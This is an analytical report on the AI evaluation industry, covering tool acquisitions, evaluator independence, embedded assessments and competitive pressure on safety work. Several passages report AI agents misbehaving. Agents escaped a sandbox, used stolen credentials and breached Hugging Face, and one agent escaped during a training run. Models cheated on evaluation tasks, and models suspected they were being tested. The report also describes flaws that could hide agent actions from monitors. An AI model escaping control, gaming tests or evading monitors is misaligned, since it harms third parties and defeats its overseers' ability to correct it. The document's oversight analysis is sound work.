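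### Promptfoo after the sale to OpenAI

Promptfoo's software tested AI applications built on almost any developer's model. A business could run the same attacks against a chatbot based on Claude and one based on GPT, then compare the results. The basic tool was free and open source, and the company made money by selling extra features to larger customers.

Promptfoo grew quickly for a company founded in 2024. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 programmers had used the tool and 130,000 used it each month. Teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies relied on it. Promptfoo had 23 employees and had raised $23.6 million, according to SiliconANGLE.

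OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo on March 9, 2026. It planned to build Promptfoo's testing into Frontier, a platform it had launched a month earlier for businesses that build and run AI agents. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* emphasises the commercial benefit to OpenAI, which gained a product already used at many of the companies it wanted as Frontier customers.

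OpenAI (2026) promised to continue building the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo also promised that the tool would keep supporting models from many developers and that the team would continue to serve existing customers. These promises had no end date, but they gave nobody outside OpenAI the power to enforce them. TinyFish, a company that publishes a newsletter on AI agents, pointed out that OpenAI had announced no barrier between the open-source project and its own commercial product. It said that customers had really been paying for Promptfoo's neutrality.

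So far, OpenAI appears to have kept its promises. In April, Promptfoo's public code page described it as part of OpenAI but still offered the tool under the permissive, open-source MIT licence and still advertised side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The software directory ecosyste.ms recorded new code for the tool on June 7.

OpenAI has also made Promptfoo more important to its own customers. On June 3, it announced that it was closing Evals, its in-house product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. Evals became read-only on October 31, with shutdown planned for November 30. According to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*, Evals could also test other developers' models, so OpenAI has not replaced a neutral tool with a biased one. If anything, customers now have more freedom, because they can keep their tests in a file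 alongside their software and run them without OpenAI's dashboard.

Customers now have less choice. In February, a business could test its chatbot with OpenAI's product or with an independent one. By June, OpenAI owned the independent product and had scheduled its own to shut down.

The licence offers some protection. OpenAI can't take back the code it has already released, so if it stopped supporting Claude, other programmers could copy the tool and add the support themselves. Maintaining such a copy, called a fork, would be hard because the tests need constant updating as models and attacks change. The fork's maintainers would need enough of the project's 248 contributors to join them, or money for a staff like the one OpenAI acquired.

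OpenAI could also favour its own models without breaking any explicit promise. It might add support for a competitor's new model three weeks late, or put the most useful tests into Frontier first. Users can check the open-source code for unfair scoring, but the code won't show them that OpenAI decided not to write a feature. TinyFish also noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 was the default judge of whether an attack had succeeded. Promptfoo chose that default before the sale, but a business comparing GPT with Claude now has more reason to choose a different judge. None of this is evidence that OpenAI has skewed a result.

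Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that businesses using several developers' models may turn to neutral suppliers such as Protect AI. By then, Protect AI, like Promptfoo, had been acquired, in its case by Palo Alto Networks. But Palo Alto Networks doesn't sell a frontier model and has no obvious reason to make Claude look worse than GPT. For a buyer comparing developers, a tool owned by a security vendor is therefore more neutral than one owned by a developer.

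### Why Goodfire stayed independent

Goodfire had the option of a much larger sale. Less than a year after its founding, the company raised $50 million from investors including Menlo Ventures and Anthropic. Anthropic contributed only $1 million, but this was its first direct investment in another start-up. By February 2026, new investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion.

That summer, OpenAI was trying to understand why its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who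 used to work at OpenAI.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, people familiar with the talks told The Information that a senior OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, or working together in some other way. That price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The talks did not lead to an agreement, and the public accounts don't establish that OpenAI made a formal offer, so the figure is better evidence of OpenAI's interest than of Goodfire's market value.

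Goodfire's managers reportedly believed that the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. That is plausible, because Goodfire would have lost some of its business if OpenAI had bought it. Suppose four developers each paid Goodfire $25 million a year. If one of them bought it, the other three would probably stop giving its staff access to their unreleased models, and Goodfire would lose $75 million of its $100 million in revenue. The buyer would have to value exclusive use of Goodfire's researchers enough to make up for that loss.

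A security vendor that buys a guardrail company has less of this problem. Cisco's customers can use Robust Intelligence's product without helping a direct competitor, and Cisco can offer it to many more customers. This may be one reason developers have bought fewer of these companies than security vendors have.

OpenAI still got part of what it wanted. Under the agreement it announced in November, Goodfire's researchers work inside OpenAI, but Goodfire remains free to sell to others. Goodfire still has to justify its decision to stay independent to investors, who could have quadrupled their money in less than a year. To be worth more than $5 billion, it will need either much higher revenue or another buyer willing to pay that much. If developers build strong interpretability teams of their own first, Goodfire's managers may regret the decision.

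### Wider use and fewer independent suppliers

An acquisition can make common failures rarer even if the product gets worse. Suppose a start-up's monitor prevents four serious failures a year at each of its 100 customers. A security vendor then buys the company and offers a simplified version that prevents only one a year per customer. If 5,000 customers use it, the total prevented rises from 400 to 5,000 a year. For failures such as leaked records and deleted databases, wider use could easily matter more than the quality of the best product.

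This argument holds only if the vendor finishes the integration and customers turn the product on. Forrester advised buyers to ask which features were available, what would come next and whether they would have to pay extra. A vendor that bought a start-up mainly to avoid appearing to lag behind its rivals may lose interest after announcing the deal.

Independent suppliers matter more when a customer needs to compare developers or doubts what one of them has reported about itself. Security vendors can buy a few of these suppliers without doing much harm, because the vendors can still test every developer's models. A purchase by a developer is more damaging, even if the developer behaves well, because its competitors have to decide whether to trust it. For example, Anthropic could reasonably worry about relying on OpenAI's testing tool, whose code page lists both companies as users.

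The effect on research into severe risks is less certain. A security vendor would keep work that helps it sell protection to businesses, such as tests for leaked data. It would have less reason to fund a two-year study of whether unreleased models hide their abilities from testers, because its customers don't run unreleased models. But most of the companies that security vendors have bought had not been doing such studies. The loss would have been larger if Goodfire had stopped working with OpenAI's competitors, although OpenAI might have given Goodfire's researchers more computing power and closer access to its models than they could get elsewhere.

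Acquisitions also influence which companies get started. A $300 million sale encourages investors to fund another team that a security vendor might buy for a similar price, and some of that money may pay for useful safety work. The sale gives investors much less reason to back a team that wants to detect deception in unreleased frontier models. The most likely buyers would be a handful of developers, and selling to any of them would make it harder for the team to examine the others.

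## Whether evaluators can be independent of the developers they test

An evaluator can depend on a developer even when the two are separate organizations. To test an unreleased model, the evaluator needs the developer's permission and usually access to its computers, documents and staff. Outside evaluators generally have no legal right to any of these, so a developer that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time or not use one at all.

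### How dependence arises

Developers usually decide whether an outside evaluation takes place. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators typically gain access when a frontier company invites or hires them, and that the company controls the terms either way. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, so they could gain from stricter rules, but the agreements that evaluators signed in 2026 support their point.

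The developer also decides what the evaluator can see. An evaluator who can only send prompts sees a model's answers but not the reasoning behind them. If the model fails to write a working cyberattack, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether it lacked the ability or deliberately held back.

Evaluators need time because rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs. A tester with time for 3,000 runs has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, but with time for 500 the chance is only 39 per cent. A developer that gives testers little time could therefore get a clean report without interfering with what they write. In April 2025, the non-profit evaluator METR complained that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

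Some evaluators also need the developer's money. OpenAI compensates outside testers with funding or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on the results, according to Stan Ventures. But future contracts can still depend on the results. If an evaluator has a $2 million yearly contract, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90 to 60 per cent, publishing the report would cost the evaluator an expected $600,000. That gives it a reason to soften the wording even if nobody at the developer asks.

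A developer can limit what an evaluator publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over outside reviewers' publications because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026. The fear is reasonable, because the same evaluator may work for their competitors, but information about how a company trains its models can be essential for judging the risk.

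### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors rely on the ratings, but since the 1970s the companies that issue the bonds have paid for most of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages could ask several agencies for a preliminary rating and hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress created, found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies also made honest mistakes about the housing market, so the conflict of interest doesn't explain all of the downgrades.

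AI developers can shop for evaluators in a similar way, and evaluators have even fewer customers to choose from. AI evaluators are also in a weaker position than Moody's was, because a developer can usually release a model without any outside evaluation. A bond issuer that rejected one rating agency had to hire another, since many pension funds and banks could only buy bonds with high ratings.

Payment is a smaller threat to evaluators' independence in AI than it was in credit ratings. Moody's earned a fee for each rating, whereas several leading AI evaluators refuse payment from developers. Refusing fees would have removed most of a rating agency's reason to please issuers, but AI evaluators that refuse them still depend on developers for access to their models.

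Evaluators' mistakes are also harder to detect than those of credit rating agencies. Investors can compare decades of ratings with the bonds that defaulted. If an evaluator estimates a model's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and the true figure is 1 in 50, several years may pass without anyone learning that the evaluator was wrong.

### Who does the testing in system cards

The best data on who evaluates frontier models comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. The study traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that carried them out and to those organisations' funders. Developers did 68 per cent of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per system card.

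The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The funding came mainly from a small group of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found that it was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

Few organisations have the skills to test AI models for deception or the ability to help make biological weapons, and few funders care enough to support them. This concentration doesn't necessarily make the field biased, but if one large funder changed its priorities, several developers could lose the same evaluator at once.

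The study includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so an unpublished payment would make an evaluator look more independent than it is. Developers also choose which evaluations to cite in their system cards. A simple count gives a benchmark that takes an afternoon the same weight as a four-month investigation, so the 68 per cent figure doesn't measure how much developers relied on their own evidence. Mapping the funding also doesn't show whether paid evaluators reached more favourable conclusions.

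System cards also omit much of the testing that outsiders do uninvited. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another ICML study, compared 186 reports that developers published about their own models with 248 third-party sources on issues such as bias and privacy. It found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. An outsider can test a released chatbot for bias without the developer's help, but can't examine how the developer uses an unreleased model.

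### Rules about money, staff and access

The simplest safeguard is to refuse payment, as AVERI does. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts access and tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR can't pay salaries with free tokens, but a test involving thousands of long runs would be expensive without them. METR was able to assess models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement because anyone can download the models' weights.

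An evaluator that refuses payments from developers may still have other financial ties to them. For example, a non-profit that refuses Anthropic's money could depend on a donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares, unless its policy covers donors too.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independent work. They cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and recusal, according to Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Recusal means that someone with a conflict of interest, such as a job offer from the developer, stays out of the work. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, also gives evaluators a common format for reporting the conditions they worked under. If one evaluator had three weeks and another had three days, readers could give their reports different weight.

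Apollo Research sells products and services, so it can't protect its independence by refusing commercial income, and rules about disclosure and staff matter more in its case. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for Apollo and the other assessors. A cooling-off period prevents an assessor from moving straight into a job that would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues recommend such periods for moves in both directions, because someone who has just left a developer may be asked to judge former colleagues' work.

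With a pooled industry fund, like the one Miles Brundage suggested, developers would not pay their evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press published a similar proposal, citing the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about financial dependence. If the fund chose the evaluators, a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work. The developer would still control access to its models, though, unless a law or the fund's rules required it to cooperate.

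Deadline pressure is easier to reduce. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how developers used AI agents internally and was not tied to a product release. A developer that isn't waiting to launch a model has less reason to hurry the assessors. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

### METR inside Anthropic

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

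Anthropic announced a much larger arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement.

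METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

Without information about model architecture, an assessor might trust Anthropic's monitoring too much. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text, software that monitors the text would miss more, and an assessor who didn't know about the design might not realize this. Anthropic withholds the information because METR also works with its competitors, but says it generally tries to share architectural details when there is a strong reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The six assessors also keep their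 work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval. Evaluators in an intermediate tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. When Anthropic cites an outside evaluation, readers therefore need to know which tier the evaluator was in.

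### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced in November, after serious incidents involving its agents, give evaluators much less access than he promised.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with access close to that of internal risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions |
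| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Six staff for four months; selected models, records and employees | Two reports; limits on using staff conversations |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Models and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general rules |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and tests | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
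| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

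A stricter rule covers conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored a monitor's warnings for a month. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This also makes it harder for employees to raise concerns. In the article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards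 for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

METR's assignment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, in which the company trained a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. The scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, has not yet been agreed.

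Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually complete account of the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI supplies computing resources, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, which allows it to check for security risks but could also let it exclude a known critic. Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot and will report which requests OpenAI declined.

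Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will study at least one. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a serious problem, but the public would learn least about the internal models, which are already the least known outside the company. Transluce itself says its access isn't "employee-like", and it intends to return for a broader assessment in early 2027.

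OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors make them public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is sensible when a report describes a security flaw that attackers could use. There is less reason to delay publishing a judgement about whether OpenAI takes its own warnings seriously.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has too much control over the assessment for it to be independent. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing capable assessors, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

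Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and access to whatever the assessors request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse. METR's position at Anthropic is much closer to this than any of the OpenAI pilots. But it has just begun, and Anthropic's willingness to accept a damaging report is still untested.

### When an assessor also sells to developers

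Goodfire's work at OpenAI resembles consulting more than auditing. Its researchers will use the company's own platform to monitor training, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. ITPro reported that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience". Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

Suppose Goodfire's platform detects no deception in a model, and someone else later discovers that the model lies about its work. Other developers would benefit from knowing how the platform missed it, but Goodfire could lose customers by publishing the failure. If Goodfire helps correct the model and then reports that the correction worked, it is also evaluating its own work.

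Accountants have faced a similar conflict. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress prohibited auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. A comparable rule for AI would let Goodfire help OpenAI train a model or vouch for the model's safety, but not both.

Goodfire has another conflict because Anthropic is one of its investors. Anthropic would benefit from a favourable report about itself and could benefit from a damaging one about OpenAI, its competitor. Anthropic supplied only 2% of the funding round it joined, so it probably has little influence over Goodfire. The prospect of selling Goodfire to OpenAI for several billion dollars could give the other shareholders a much stronger reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

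Anthropic says outside evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess or depend on it financially. A complete rule would also cover cases where the developer owns shares in the evaluator or the two are in takeover talks.

Apollo has a different conflict of interest. It sells Watcher, which competes with OpenAI's own safeguards, so it could gain sales by making those safeguards look weak. But it could also lose access to unreleased models if a report angered OpenAI. These opposing incentives don't necessarily cancel out. Readers can judge Apollo's findings more easily if it publishes the evidence and discloses what it sells.

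### Do evaluations mainly help developers?

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, believes that evaluators do more harm than good. He argues that finding a dangerous ability protects nobody unless a law forces the developer to act on it, and that no outside evaluation has ever blocked or postponed a model. He also thinks evaluators have reversed the burden of proof by leaving outsiders to prove that a particular model is dangerous. Since leading experts warn that AI could kill everyone, he wants developers to prove that their work is safe.

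Alfour's third objection is that evaluators aren't independent of developers. Developers control when evaluators get access and what evaluators must keep confidential, and many evaluators have staff who have worked for developers. Alfour says insiders have told him they can't criticise the companies publicly without risking their access. In his view, evaluators use donations and public money to do free testing for the companies, which then benefit from the good publicity.

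Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have promoted somewhat frightening findings about their models' abilities to their own advantage. A report that a model is unusually good at hacking is a warning, but it also shows customers that the model is powerful.

The best reply is that laws can't rely on evaluators until competent ones exist. Several governments have passed laws on frontier AI, and Illinois will require independent audits. Defenders of evaluators say that evaluators' research helped get such laws passed, and that legislators can more easily require testing when people already know how to do it. American drug regulation developed in this way. From 1938, drug makers had to show that their products were safe, and from 1962, that they worked. Each law followed a public disaster and gave more power to a regulator that already existed.

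This answers Alfour's claim that evaluations are useless without regulation, because today's evaluations can prepare for regulation. It also weakens his argument about the burden of proof. Before evaluators existed, developers could already release models without proving them safe, so closing METR wouldn't give anyone the power to stop them. Alfour would be right if evaluators had drawn enough money and attention away from campaigns for stricter laws, but nobody has measured whether they have.

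The defenders' reply on independence is weaker. They point out that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee because expertise is scarce, but those regulators can demand documents from banks, whereas evaluators have to ask developers for them. The Illinois audit will partly address this from 2028, though it won't stop a developer from releasing a model that an evaluator considers dangerous.

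### What happened to unwelcome findings

METR's experience with OpenAI is evidence against the strongest version of Alfour's claim, because METR kept its access after at least one public criticism. In April 2025, METR complained about the short testing period for o3 and reported that the model tended to cheat on tests. OpenAI still worked with METR on GPT-5 that August, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A less famous evaluator might be more likely to lose access after criticizing OpenAI, since fewer people would notice.

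OpenAI has even publicised some awkward results. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) praises METR for checking how GPT-5.4 had succeeded at its tasks. GPT-5.4 initially appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. METR's reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of them, and excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI also reports Apollo's finding that GPT-5.5 showed signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52 per cent of samples from one experiment. Publishing these results made the company's evidence more credible without requiring it to delay a model.

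METR and Redwood Research found more serious problems when they reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11, 2026. One flaw could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor, and Codex agents may have had a way to bypass security restrictions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

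This case supports arguments on both sides. Without outside testers, the public would probably not have learned about important flaws that OpenAI had missed. But OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary more than ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions on their own.

In other cases, METR has had more freedom to discuss redactions and revisions. METR's Lucas Sato publicly listed the kinds of material missing from its GPT-5 report, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the redactions hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR also read Anthropic's unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and published its opinion of the redactions (METR, 2026). When Anthropic planned changes to another risk report after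 an outside review, METR published both its original and updated reviews and explained the differences (METR, 2026), so readers could check whether METR had changed its mind because of new evidence or had only softened its tone.

Restrictions on access may do more damage than redactions because the evaluator never learns what it has missed. METR and Redwood had only six days at OpenAI to investigate how its models had broken into Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later said that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

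These cases come from evaluators that were given access and were able to publish. A developer that turns an evaluator away, or an evaluator that drops a criticism to protect its access, rarely leaves a public record. Published findings therefore make evaluators look more independent than they are on average. Transluce's promise to list the requests that OpenAI declines should make some refusals visible.

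## How competition affects safety work at frontier developers

Competition affects how much time, computing power and staff a developer's managers give to safety work, through ordinary business choices such as a launch date or a budget. Outside evaluators see the work only after those decisions are made, and a developer rarely announces that it skipped a test to beat a rival. Most of the evidence therefore comes from insiders who complained and from changes in what developers promise.

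### Release dates

More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If the company delayed a new model by a month, it would lose some of that revenue because some customers would switch to a rival that had just released a better one, but others could keep using the previous model.

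In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models' safety from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter and described tests as less thorough as OpenAI tried to keep its competitive edge. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but have since sometimes had less than a week. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations faster.

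METR's complaint about o3 that same month supports the claim about short deadlines, but the claim about OpenAI's motive rests on anonymous sources. A shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing, since 20 testers can do in a week what would take one tester several months, and software can run thousands of attacks at once.

Some safety tests, however, can't be done quickly. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to help judge whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer that waited for the results before every release would fall behind competitors that didn't, so developers rely on quicker tests that give less certain results.

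### Computing power and staff

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. According to Windows Central, Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He also said the team had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised fifth. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this.

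OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, in October 2024. It closed its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated purpose, in February 2026. These closures make it harder for outsiders to tell how much safety work OpenAI does. When the company had a superalignment team, they could at least ask whether that team had received the fifth of computing power it was promised. The closures don't prove that OpenAI does less safety work, because it moved staff to other teams and still employs many safety researchers.

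Safety researchers have to compete for chips with colleagues who can use the chips to make money. At $3 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 chips for a year would cost about $263 million. A product manager can show how much revenue the chips would bring in, whereas a researcher studying deception may end a year's work with only a failed method.

Anthropic uses a voluntary framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, to manage catastrophic risks. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it acknowledges that safety goals sometimes require sacrifices from other parts of the company and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The company publishes a list of safety goals partly so that missing them would be embarrassing. Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that it could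 also promise minimum staffing or spending for those goals.

The staff needed to meet a safety commitment could be expensive. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected that meeting one of its security standards would take 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. That would be 265 to 530 of the roughly 5,300 people it had in September 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious public failure of a frontier developer's testing. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. While searching for the test answers, the agents gained access to five customer datasets that seemed to relate to such tests. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents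 Hacked Hugging Face*.

OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, used stolen credentials and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. In August it called the breach a "warning shot" and said the main model involved was an internal one running with reduced safeguards. It also promised stronger isolation and more monitoring.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that competition was partly to blame for the Hugging Face hack. In a lawsuit filed on November 16, he accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. The state also says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly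 reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the higher figure counts OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

The most relevant allegation is that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Stopping a large training run wastes expensive computing time, so a company in a hurry might not want software to stop one automatically. But the delay could also have resulted from a simple mistake in the alarm's design.

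No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations in which testers had deliberately removed safeguards. This weakens the argument that OpenAI's culture is unusually bad, but competition could still be a cause because the two companies compete with each other.

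The financial penalties in California's lawsuit against OpenAI could be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations very differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A more important demand is that the court force OpenAI to change its business practices, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. An order to test more slowly could cost OpenAI far more than the fines if competitors didn't have to follow it.

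### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles the most serious risks. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and only if it judged that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make some tests for disinformation voluntary.

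The clause relies on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that one model adds when others are already available. If a rival's model will help anyone plan a cyberattack, attackers can use it instead, so strict safeguards on OpenAI's models prevent fewer attacks. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards without adding much danger.

This reasoning is much less reassuring when several developers use it. If one careless developer blocks 60 per cent of harmful requests and two careful ones each block 99 per cent, each careful developer could drop to 70 per cent and argue that attackers already had an easier option. If the careless developer then fixed its model, attackers would still have two weakly protected models to choose from.

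OpenAI has kept its Preparedness Framework. In 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, the company said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic made a larger change to its safety policy in February 2026. It had described the earlier policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training became too capable for the company's security, Anthropic would "pause training" until the security was good enough. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

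| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or withdraw the model | For the most capable models, delay if Anthropic has a clear lead or its close rivals all have strong safeguards |
| Rival lacks equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own | No promise to delay |
| Protecting weights from state hackers | Required if AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
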